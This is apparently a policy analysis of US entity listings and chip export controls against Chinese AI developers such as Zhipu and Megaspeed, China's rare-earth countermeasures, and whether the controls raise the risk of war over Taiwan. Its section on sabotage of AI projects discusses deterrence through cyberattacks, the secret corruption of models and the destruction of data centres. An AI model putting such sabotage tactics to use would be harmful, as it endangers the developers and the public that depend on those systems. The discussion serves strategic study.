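Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, develops large language models. BIS listed it in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice named no weapon or contract, and Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. As a Chinese company, Zhipu already needed a licence for advanced chips, so the listing mainly affected its access to other American goods and software. The listing probably mattered more from 2026, when BIS began to consider H200 sales to China case by case, because a listed firm normally still faces a presumption of denial.

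The sanctions listing did not stop Zhipu from raising money. In January 2026 it sold shares in Hong Kong for about $560 million and released an image model trained on Huawei's chips. Its worst setbacks came later and had other causes. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new US rule on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027.

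The same rule may hurt Zhipu's competitor Moonshot even more. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. The rule applies to both companies whether or not they are listed. The controls on chips therefore seem to matter much more to a Chinese AI developer than being listed does.

### The suspended rule on majority-owned firms

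SenseTime could treat its subsidiaries as exempt because the Entity List covered only the legal entities it named. BIS tried to close this gap on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that BIS adds direct and indirect stakes together. If one listed firm owns 30 per cent of a company and another owns 25 per cent, the rule covers that company even if neither controls it alone.

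The rule was in force for six weeks. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and after Trump met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month, each government agreed to suspend its measure for a year. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the two suspensions as an exchange. Another firm, ArentFox Schiff, notes that the Treasury Secretary announced the US suspension in a television interview, although the rule was BIS's.

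In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension of its ownership rule until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026 the rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. China extended by two months its own suspension of measures against some American firms, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

### Chinese model developers in 2026

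The US government has been reluctant to list more Chinese AI developers. In 2025 the committee that oversees the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the Commerce Department held off on listing them to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) relays this from Reuters, which cited two unnamed sources. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a fuller Chinese account of the Reuters report, adds that BIS listed nobody between October 2025 and June 2026, which a CSIS researcher called the longest gap in more than a decade.

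On 23 November 2026 BIS listed seven firms, all in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Six belong to the group around Megaspeed, which rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. The seventh, Apex, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which BIS did not list. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had happened.

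Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will use every legal means to defend itself. Liang reports that Speedmatrix, one of the Megaspeed firms, pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. The pledge connects Alibaba to Megaspeed's business but does not show that any chips went to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security may use the Entity List in this way more often. In its November rule on overseas data centres, it threatens to list foreigners who help companies evade the new restrictions.

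### Which firm sanctions are containment

The table applies the four tests of containment to each measure. "No sign" means there is no good public evidence that the measure passes that test.

| Measure | Fear of decline | Targets growth | Would outlast good behaviour | Accepts more risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | No sign | No | No | No sign |
| Huawei, 2019–20 | Yes, in 5G | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
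| SenseTime, 2019 and 2021 | No sign | No | Untested | No sign |
| Zhipu, 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Probably | No sign |
| Investment rule, 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No sign |
| Ownership rule, 2025 | No sign | Indirectly | Unclear | No |
| Pentagon list, 2026 | No sign | Barely | Probably | No sign |
| Megaspeed, 2026 | No sign | Indirectly | Unclear | No sign |

Huawei is the strongest case. In February 2020 the US Attorney General, William Barr, warned that China had taken the lead in 5G and that the United States, for the first time, was not leading the next era of technology. BIS cut off Huawei's chips three months later. Barr's warning is the kind of forecast that the first test requires, and it is clearer than anything officials published about AI chips. The third test is harder to apply. Trump suggested in May 2019 that a trade deal might include Huawei, which made the sanction seem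 negotiable. But no deal of that kind followed, and Huawei stayed on the list after US prosecutors settled with its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in 2021.

BIS listed Zhipu for what it was developing, so the company could satisfy the government only by giving up much of its business. The purpose of the listing was therefore containment, but its effect was weak because DeepSeek and Moonshot could carry on. The ownership rule and the Megaspeed listings serve only to make other restrictions harder to evade, so they contribute to containment only as far as those restrictions do.

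The Pentagon cited direct or indirect affiliations with Chinese state entities as its grounds for listing firms, according to Times of Oman's *United States adds popular Chinese firms to Pentagon's "Chinese military company" list* (2026). These grounds concern a firm's connections rather than its conduct, and a large Chinese company may find such connections almost impossible to avoid. A ban on defence contracts does little to slow such a company's growth.

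### Which kind carries more risk

Sanctions that target growth should be more dangerous in principle, because the firm cannot escape them and other Chinese companies can see that they could be next. Global Times reports that China's foreign ministry already accuses the United States of using the Entity List to "suppress and contain" Chinese companies. A sanction for a specific violation does less to lower China's expectations of future trade, provided Beijing believes the stated reason.

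The best evidence that sanctions on Chinese firms can provoke Beijing is the ownership rule, which could have reached a very large number of companies regardless of their conduct. China announced its rare-earth controls ten days later, and the two governments then suspended the measures together. The rule may not have caused the Chinese controls, since other disputes were under way, but it was clearly part of the conflict. By contrast, the listing of SenseTime and 27 others in October 2019 did not stop the two countries from announcing the outline of a trade deal four days later. The Commerce Department's reluctance to list DeepSeek suggests that American officials also expect such listings to provoke Beijing.

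The prosecution of Meng is a serious counterexample, because it concerned alleged conduct but still provoked one of the harshest responses. Canada arrested her at the request of the United States in December 2018. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, and it held them until she was freed almost three years later. The importance of the target may therefore matter as much as the reason for the sanction. Measures against a national champion, its leaders or hundreds of firms together appear riskier than listing a single laboratory like Zhipu.

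This judgement rests on a handful of cases, and in none of them did the dispute become a military confrontation.

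## China's responses and the risk of a military crisis

China has answered US technology controls mostly with export controls of its own. It began by restricting minor metals and acting against a single American company. By 2025 it was restricting sales of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. The United States had to make concessions to keep supplies coming.

### Measures and answers since 2022

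| US step | Chinese answer | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | 9 weeks |
| October 2023: tighter chip and equipment rules | Export licences for graphite | 3 days |
| December 2024: memory controls, 140 organisations listed | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 day |
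| April 2025: new tariffs | Matching tariffs, export licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| September 2025: ownership rule | Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing Chinese ones | 10 days |
| November 2026: rule on overseas data centres | Threat of countermeasures | 1 day |

Some Chinese measures did not immediately follow an American action. In May 2023 China stopped operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, citing security risks. In July, days after the Netherlands announced its own limits on chipmaking equipment, China said that exporters of gallium and germanium, metals important in advanced electronics, would need licences. But China opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia a week after the American rules of December 2024.

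The rare earth confrontation of April 2025 began with tariffs, not chips. Copeland described it that July in an interview for Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025). Trump announced a tariff of about 34 per cent on Chinese goods and then raised it to 145 per cent. China retaliated in kind and held back rare earths. On 12 May the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days, the United States to about 30 per cent and China to 10 per cent. Copeland calls rare earths China's "ace of spades" and thinks they produced the deal, but he also says that a flight from the dollar had already pushed Trump to retreat from his first round of tariffs.

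The October confrontation was more closely connected to the chip dispute because it followed the American rule on majority-owned firms. China claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing even tiny amounts of its rare earths, much as the United States controls chips made in Taiwan. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi agreed to suspend the new measures.

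Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, better communication about the risks of AI, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027.

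The technology dispute continued between the meetings. In June, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that in October it objected to an order for US civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

In August, China moved from statements to countermeasures. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that China barred six US organisations from dealing with anyone in the country, tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States, and opened a security review of imported printers. The measures responded to the US telecoms regulator's restrictions on Chinese routers, drones and undersea cables, among other things. China's commerce ministry called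 its measures "overall restrained".

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect two days later, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. As of early December, China appears to have taken no countermeasures.

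### Spiral, bargaining or both

These exchanges look like a spiral in some ways. China's first mineral controls affected small markets, but its October 2025 controls could have disrupted much of the world's manufacturing. Each government also describes its own measures as defensive and the other's as aggressive.

American and Chinese leaders stopped escalating twice in 2025, after about five weeks in the spring and three weeks in the autumn, and both sides gave something up each time. They seem to have understood each other's threats quite well, whereas leaders in a true spiral misread each other and cannot easily stop.

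China has also been careful about how much it concedes. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says that China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned not to fulfil its promises all at once. Holding back concessions for later use suggests that China expects to keep bargaining.

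The two governments are therefore mainly bargaining, but each round leaves new restrictions in place. In November 2026, rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Each country is also trying to replace what the other can withhold. If they succeed, each will have less to lose from a complete break, and the threat of a break will restrain them less.

Rare earths may have made a military crisis less likely, because they give Beijing a way to hurt the United States without using force. Japan had no comparable leverage in 1941. China may lose this leverage, since the United States could presumably rebuild its rare earth industry given time and money. Copeland says that the United States produced about 30 per cent of the world's rare earths some 35 years ago and now produces almost none. If China expected to lose its leverage, it would have a reason to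 use it sooner.

So far, China has kept its military pressure separate from the chip dispute and has answered economic measures with economic ones. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China held large exercises and fired missiles to signal anger about Taiwan's political status. Its economic response was milder. According to *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022), China mostly restricted Taiwanese farm exports and left semiconductors alone, because it depended on Taiwan for more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips.

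### Copeland's warning and his later view

Copeland wrote that article a few weeks after Pelosi's visit. He argued that China's chance of catching up with the United States depended on Taiwanese chips, as Japan's position in the 1930s had depended on oil that Britain and the United States controlled. If Chinese leaders suspected that Washington would cut off those chips, they might decide to take Taiwan at once to avoid a long decline. He noted that in June of that year a prominent Chinese economist had said China should seize Taiwan's chip factories if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

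He advised assuring Beijing that it would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, while denying it the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced ones. China's leaders would dislike remaining dependent, but they would not expect their economy to collapse. In return, he wanted China to end practices such as technology theft and to act moderately abroad.

The United States followed only half of this advice. On 7 October 2022, about six weeks after the article appeared, it restricted both the machines and the most advanced AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. More than four years later, China has not attacked. This counts somewhat against the comparison with 1941, but Copeland wrote only that China might attack, and the cutoff was partial. Chinese companies could still buy most kinds of Taiwanese chip, and they found ways to use many of the restricted ones.

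By July 2025 Copeland viewed the restrictions more favourably. Asked whether they had simply made China work harder on its own chips, he said China had been trying to become self-sufficient anyway and the restrictions had obviously slowed it. He favoured keeping them, though he accepted that there were ways around them.

Copeland also thought an invasion of Taiwan very unlikely. Trade equals 38 per cent of China's GDP, and he cited an estimate that sanctions after an invasion would shrink the economy by 17 per cent. China's rulers need growth to keep order at home. They also know China's history, and he counted at least five dynasties that fell after getting too involved abroad.

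Copeland's two positions are consistent on the machines and on the need for the United States to protect China's confidence in trade as a whole. In 2025 he praised Joe Biden for telling Xi that Washington wanted to reduce its risks, not separate the two economies. The positions are harder to reconcile on advanced chips, which in 2022 he wanted the United States to promise China. The best explanation is probably that Chinese leaders can tolerate losing a few products as long as they expect the rest of their trade to continue. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can say in advance how many lost products would be too many.

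In 2025, Copeland thought the years from 1750 to 1776 were a better guide to the present than 1941. In that period Britain was the declining power, and it restricted the trade and industry of its growing American colonies until they fought to break free. This comparison suits the chip controls better in one respect, because Britain's restrictions held back the colonies' growth over decades, while the 1941 oil embargo threatened to bring Japan to a halt.

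### Oil in 1941 and chips now

The oil embargo and the chip controls both withheld something a rising Asian power could not easily make for itself, but they differ in several ways that affect the risk of war.

| | Oil, 1941 | AI chips, 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nearly complete within weeks | Tightened and loosened over four years |
| Breadth | Three-quarters of Japan's overseas trade | A few kinds of chip, and some equipment |
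| Substitutes | Very few | Domestic, smuggled, licensed and rented chips |
| Could an attacker capture the supply? | Yes, in South-East Asia | Probably not in working order |
| Nuclear weapons | None | On both sides |

Rapid decline gives leaders a deadline. Japan attacked less than five months after losing its oil, while it still had fuel for a campaign. Without new supplies, its ships and aircraft would soon have stopped. Copeland estimates that the embargo was making Japan decline by about 20 per cent a year. Chips, unlike oil, are not consumed by use, so China's existing data centres keep running without new chips, and only their growth slows. Chinese leaders therefore have much more time to wait, negotiate or find other supplies.

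The US controls are also much narrower than the embargo on Japan, which Japan's leaders believed threatened the survival of their state. The controls deny China products that may matter a great deal in future but that most of its factories do not need today.

Copeland notes that Japan tried to make synthetic oil in the 1930s and failed. China does have substitutes for US chips, though they are inferior. Chinese companies have also supplemented Huawei's chips with licensed H200s and with chips in foreign data centres. The November rule targets their use of foreign data centres, which makes the chip controls somewhat more like the 1941 oil embargo. A ban on ordinary Taiwanese chips, the kind used in cars and household goods, would resemble the embargo much more closely.

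Taiwan may itself restrict more sales to China. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported in June that Taipei was considering limits in line with American ones, although its leaders were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest. Such limits on AI chips would move further from Copeland's 2022 advice but would still be far from a general cutoff.

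Nuclear weapons make a direct attack on the United States far more dangerous than it was in 1941. Japan hoped to fight a limited war and negotiate a settlement. A Chinese leader with the same hope would have to consider that the war might destroy China's cities. But Beijing might also think that Washington would not risk a nuclear attack on American cities to defend Taiwan. Nuclear weapons are therefore better at deterring a Chinese attack like Pearl Harbor than a blockade or invasion of the island.

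### Would a chip cutoff make an attack on Taiwan more likely?

People who think chip controls endanger Taiwan make two arguments. One is that China has less to lose from a war once it can no longer buy the island's best chips. The other is that China has more reason to seize the factories if it cannot buy what they make.

A rough calculation shows how different these are in size. Suppose sanctions would cost China 17 per cent of its output, as estimated, and that 2 of those 17 points come from losing Taiwanese chips, a split invented for illustration. If China has already lost the chips, an invasion costs it 15 points instead of 17. Suppose it also has a one-in-ten chance of capturing working factories and regaining the 2 points. That chance is worth only 0.2 points on average. At those odds, the factories would have to be worth one and a half times China's annual output to make up for the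 other 15 points of lost trade.

The figure of one in ten may be too high. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, is useless without its suppliers. Its most advanced production lines need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals, and design software from several countries. An army that captured the buildings would still lack these supplies. Copeland adds that the fighting might destroy the factories by accident.

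Pham and Scholten present this as an answer to Copeland's theory. Conquest can replace trade in oil, grain or gas, because an invader can keep extracting them. Retreating Allied forces wrecked the oil installations in the Dutch East Indies, but Japan restored most of the output by 1943. An invader cannot replace trade this way when the product depends on firms in a dozen other countries. Pham and Scholten accept that if TSMC could work with only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a strong reason to invade.

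This is a convincing argument against seizing the factories, but it gives less support to the claim that supply chains deter war. Supply chains can deter China only if it benefits from them, and the more of TSMC's products the United States withholds, the less China would lose if production stopped.

Beijing may also be reducing its own dependence on Taiwan's chip factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on Chinese companies' use of foreign factories, including TSMC's, for advanced chips. A government that planned to capture those factories would be unlikely to stop its companies from using them, so a ban would suggest that China does not plan to do so. But it would also weaken deterrence by removing one of China's economic reasons to avoid a war.

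China might also want to deny Taiwan's chips to the United States, and this third motive deserves more attention than the wish to seize the factories. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Nvidia's next generation of AI systems relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, and new American factories may not produce enough to replace them in time. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that the same chips could become a trap for the United States.

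Destroying the factories would deprive the United States of most of its supply of new AI chips. China would lose less, because it mostly cannot buy those chips. Chinese leaders who thought only about relative power might find this attractive, but they would still lose trade and risk nuclear war, and they could expect the United States to rebuild. Denying the United States these chips therefore makes sense only for a government that believes AI will soon decide the balance of power and that it is about to lose.

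The evidence suggests that chips are not the main reason China wants Taiwan. China's claim to the island dates from the civil war that ended in 1949, long before Taiwan made advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* summarises a Reuters report from October 2026 that US officials increasingly think an invasion unlikely before 2028. Their two reasons, neither of which concerns chips, were the disruption that anti-corruption purges have caused in China's armed forces and Beijing's interest in Taiwan's 2028 election.

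Chip controls could still affect the timing of an attack China already wanted to make, or tip a close decision. By the rough calculation above, their main effect would be a small reduction in the cost of attacking.

### Sabotage of AI projects

A state that feared a rival's AI programme might try to disable the programme itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose basing deterrence on this possibility. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

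One argument for deterrence through sabotage begins with the possibility of a "strategic monopoly". AI far more capable than people might let one country find all its rival's missile submarines, for example, or build defences that no missile could penetrate. The rival's survival would then depend on that country's restraint. The rival's leaders would have a strong reason to act before this happened, and they could attack the large, vulnerable data centres that AI projects depend on. A government that knows its bid for dominance would provoke sabotage may decide not to make one.

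*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Taiwan's factories are part of those supply chains, so the most violent sabotage could itself start a war over Taiwan.

In Copeland's terms, sabotage is a preventive measure short of preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and the United States came to accept China's bomb after its first test in 1964. These cases show that leaders consider prevention when a rival is about to gain a powerful weapon, but may decide against it.

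*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that the proposal can be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to disrupt it. Both conditions are weak points. From outside, an ordinary data centre may look much like one that is about to produce a dominant AI. Suppose that one large project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that spies correctly identify 90 per cent of the real bids but raise a false alarm about 10 per cent of the other projects. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a project that was not making a bid for dominance.

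The second weak point is the assumption that a narrow lead in AI can be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that dominating a rival may require a very large lead, and that rivals can avoid falling that far behind by stealing a leading model. The paper agrees that a state that expected to be dominated soon would have a strong incentive to attack, perhaps even with ballistic missiles. It treats this as a reason not to race, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will keep the peace.

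Chip controls reduce this danger in some ways and increase it in others. They slow China's projects, so the United States has less reason to sabotage them. But they widen the American lead, which gives China more reason to fear being dominated. They make theft less useful, since a stolen model still needs chips to run on. They also leave China with less to lose in an exchange of attacks on data centres, since its sites are much smaller than the largest American ones.

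The danger also depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that even if China is not racing to build superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. American officials who justify the controls as a way to win such a race may therefore help cause the fear that makes sabotage attractive.

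### An incident at sea

Miscalculation is the most common way for a crisis to start, even when neither government wants one. Chinese, Taiwanese and American ships and aircraft operate close together. On 1 October 2026, according to *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, Taiwan's coast guard used a water cannon on a Chinese fishing boat near the Pratas Islands and towed it away. The incident appears to have drawn little reaction, but if a fisherman had drowned, Beijing would have been under pressure to respond.

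Speaking in Taipei in September, a Stanford scholar urged Taiwan and the United States to prepare for this kind of crisis and not focus only on deterring a full-scale war, because China's "grey-zone" pressure could set off a crisis first (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan, U.S. must counter China gray-zone pressure*, 2026). Grey-zone pressure is hostile activity short of open fighting, such as coast guard patrols in disputed waters.

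An economic dispute could make a collision harder to settle, though it would not cause one. Leaders who have just accused each other of coercion are more likely to see an accident as deliberate. Leaders who have recently backed down over trade may feel unable to back down again. If the two governments have already cut most of their trade, they have less to offer each other and less to lose by refusing to settle.

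Good economic prospects can help end a crisis. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing in China, which held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The two governments settled the crisis with a carefully worded letter of regret. China was about to join the World Trade Organization and needed American goodwill, so it had a strong reason not to prolong the crisis, though the two governments might have settled it anyway. The same collision during the tariff war of April 2025 might have led to a longer crisis.

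China may also close lines of communication to show its anger. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, it cancelled several kinds of military talks with the United States, and most did not resume until after a summit in November 2023. If Beijing did the same over a chip rule, officers would find it harder to explain an accident quickly. The 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi reduce this danger for now, because the two can talk directly and expect to meet again in Miami in December.

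A military crisis is probably most likely to begin at sea, because one can start there without anyone deciding to start it. The role of the chip controls would also be harder to identify there than elsewhere, since they would be one grievance among several. A general collapse of trade or a dispute over arms sales to Taiwan would probably matter more.

### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to measure how the controls have changed the risk of war. Such a study would be hard to do because the United States and China have not gone to war and the controls affect only one country as large as China. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a tariff war and the growth of China's navy in the same years could also have changed the risk.

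In a war game that CSIS published in 2023, players fought over an invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In another, published in 2025, they fought over a blockade 26 times. Both games began after China had decided to act, so they show how a war might go but not whether chip controls make one more likely. The American officials' estimate about 2028 is more relevant to that question, but it covers the overall chance of an invasion and does not separate out the effect of any one policy.

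Public statements from Beijing are also weak evidence, because ministries want Washington to expect retaliation whether or not they plan any. They are more useful for showing whether officials link chip controls to Taiwan. If Chinese officials began to describe the controls as a reason to settle Taiwan's status soon, the comparison with 1941 would become much more worrying. Their statements in November 2026 did not link the two. The ministries threatened economic countermeasures over the new rule. Two days later, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations. China's official account of the meeting did not mention chip controls.
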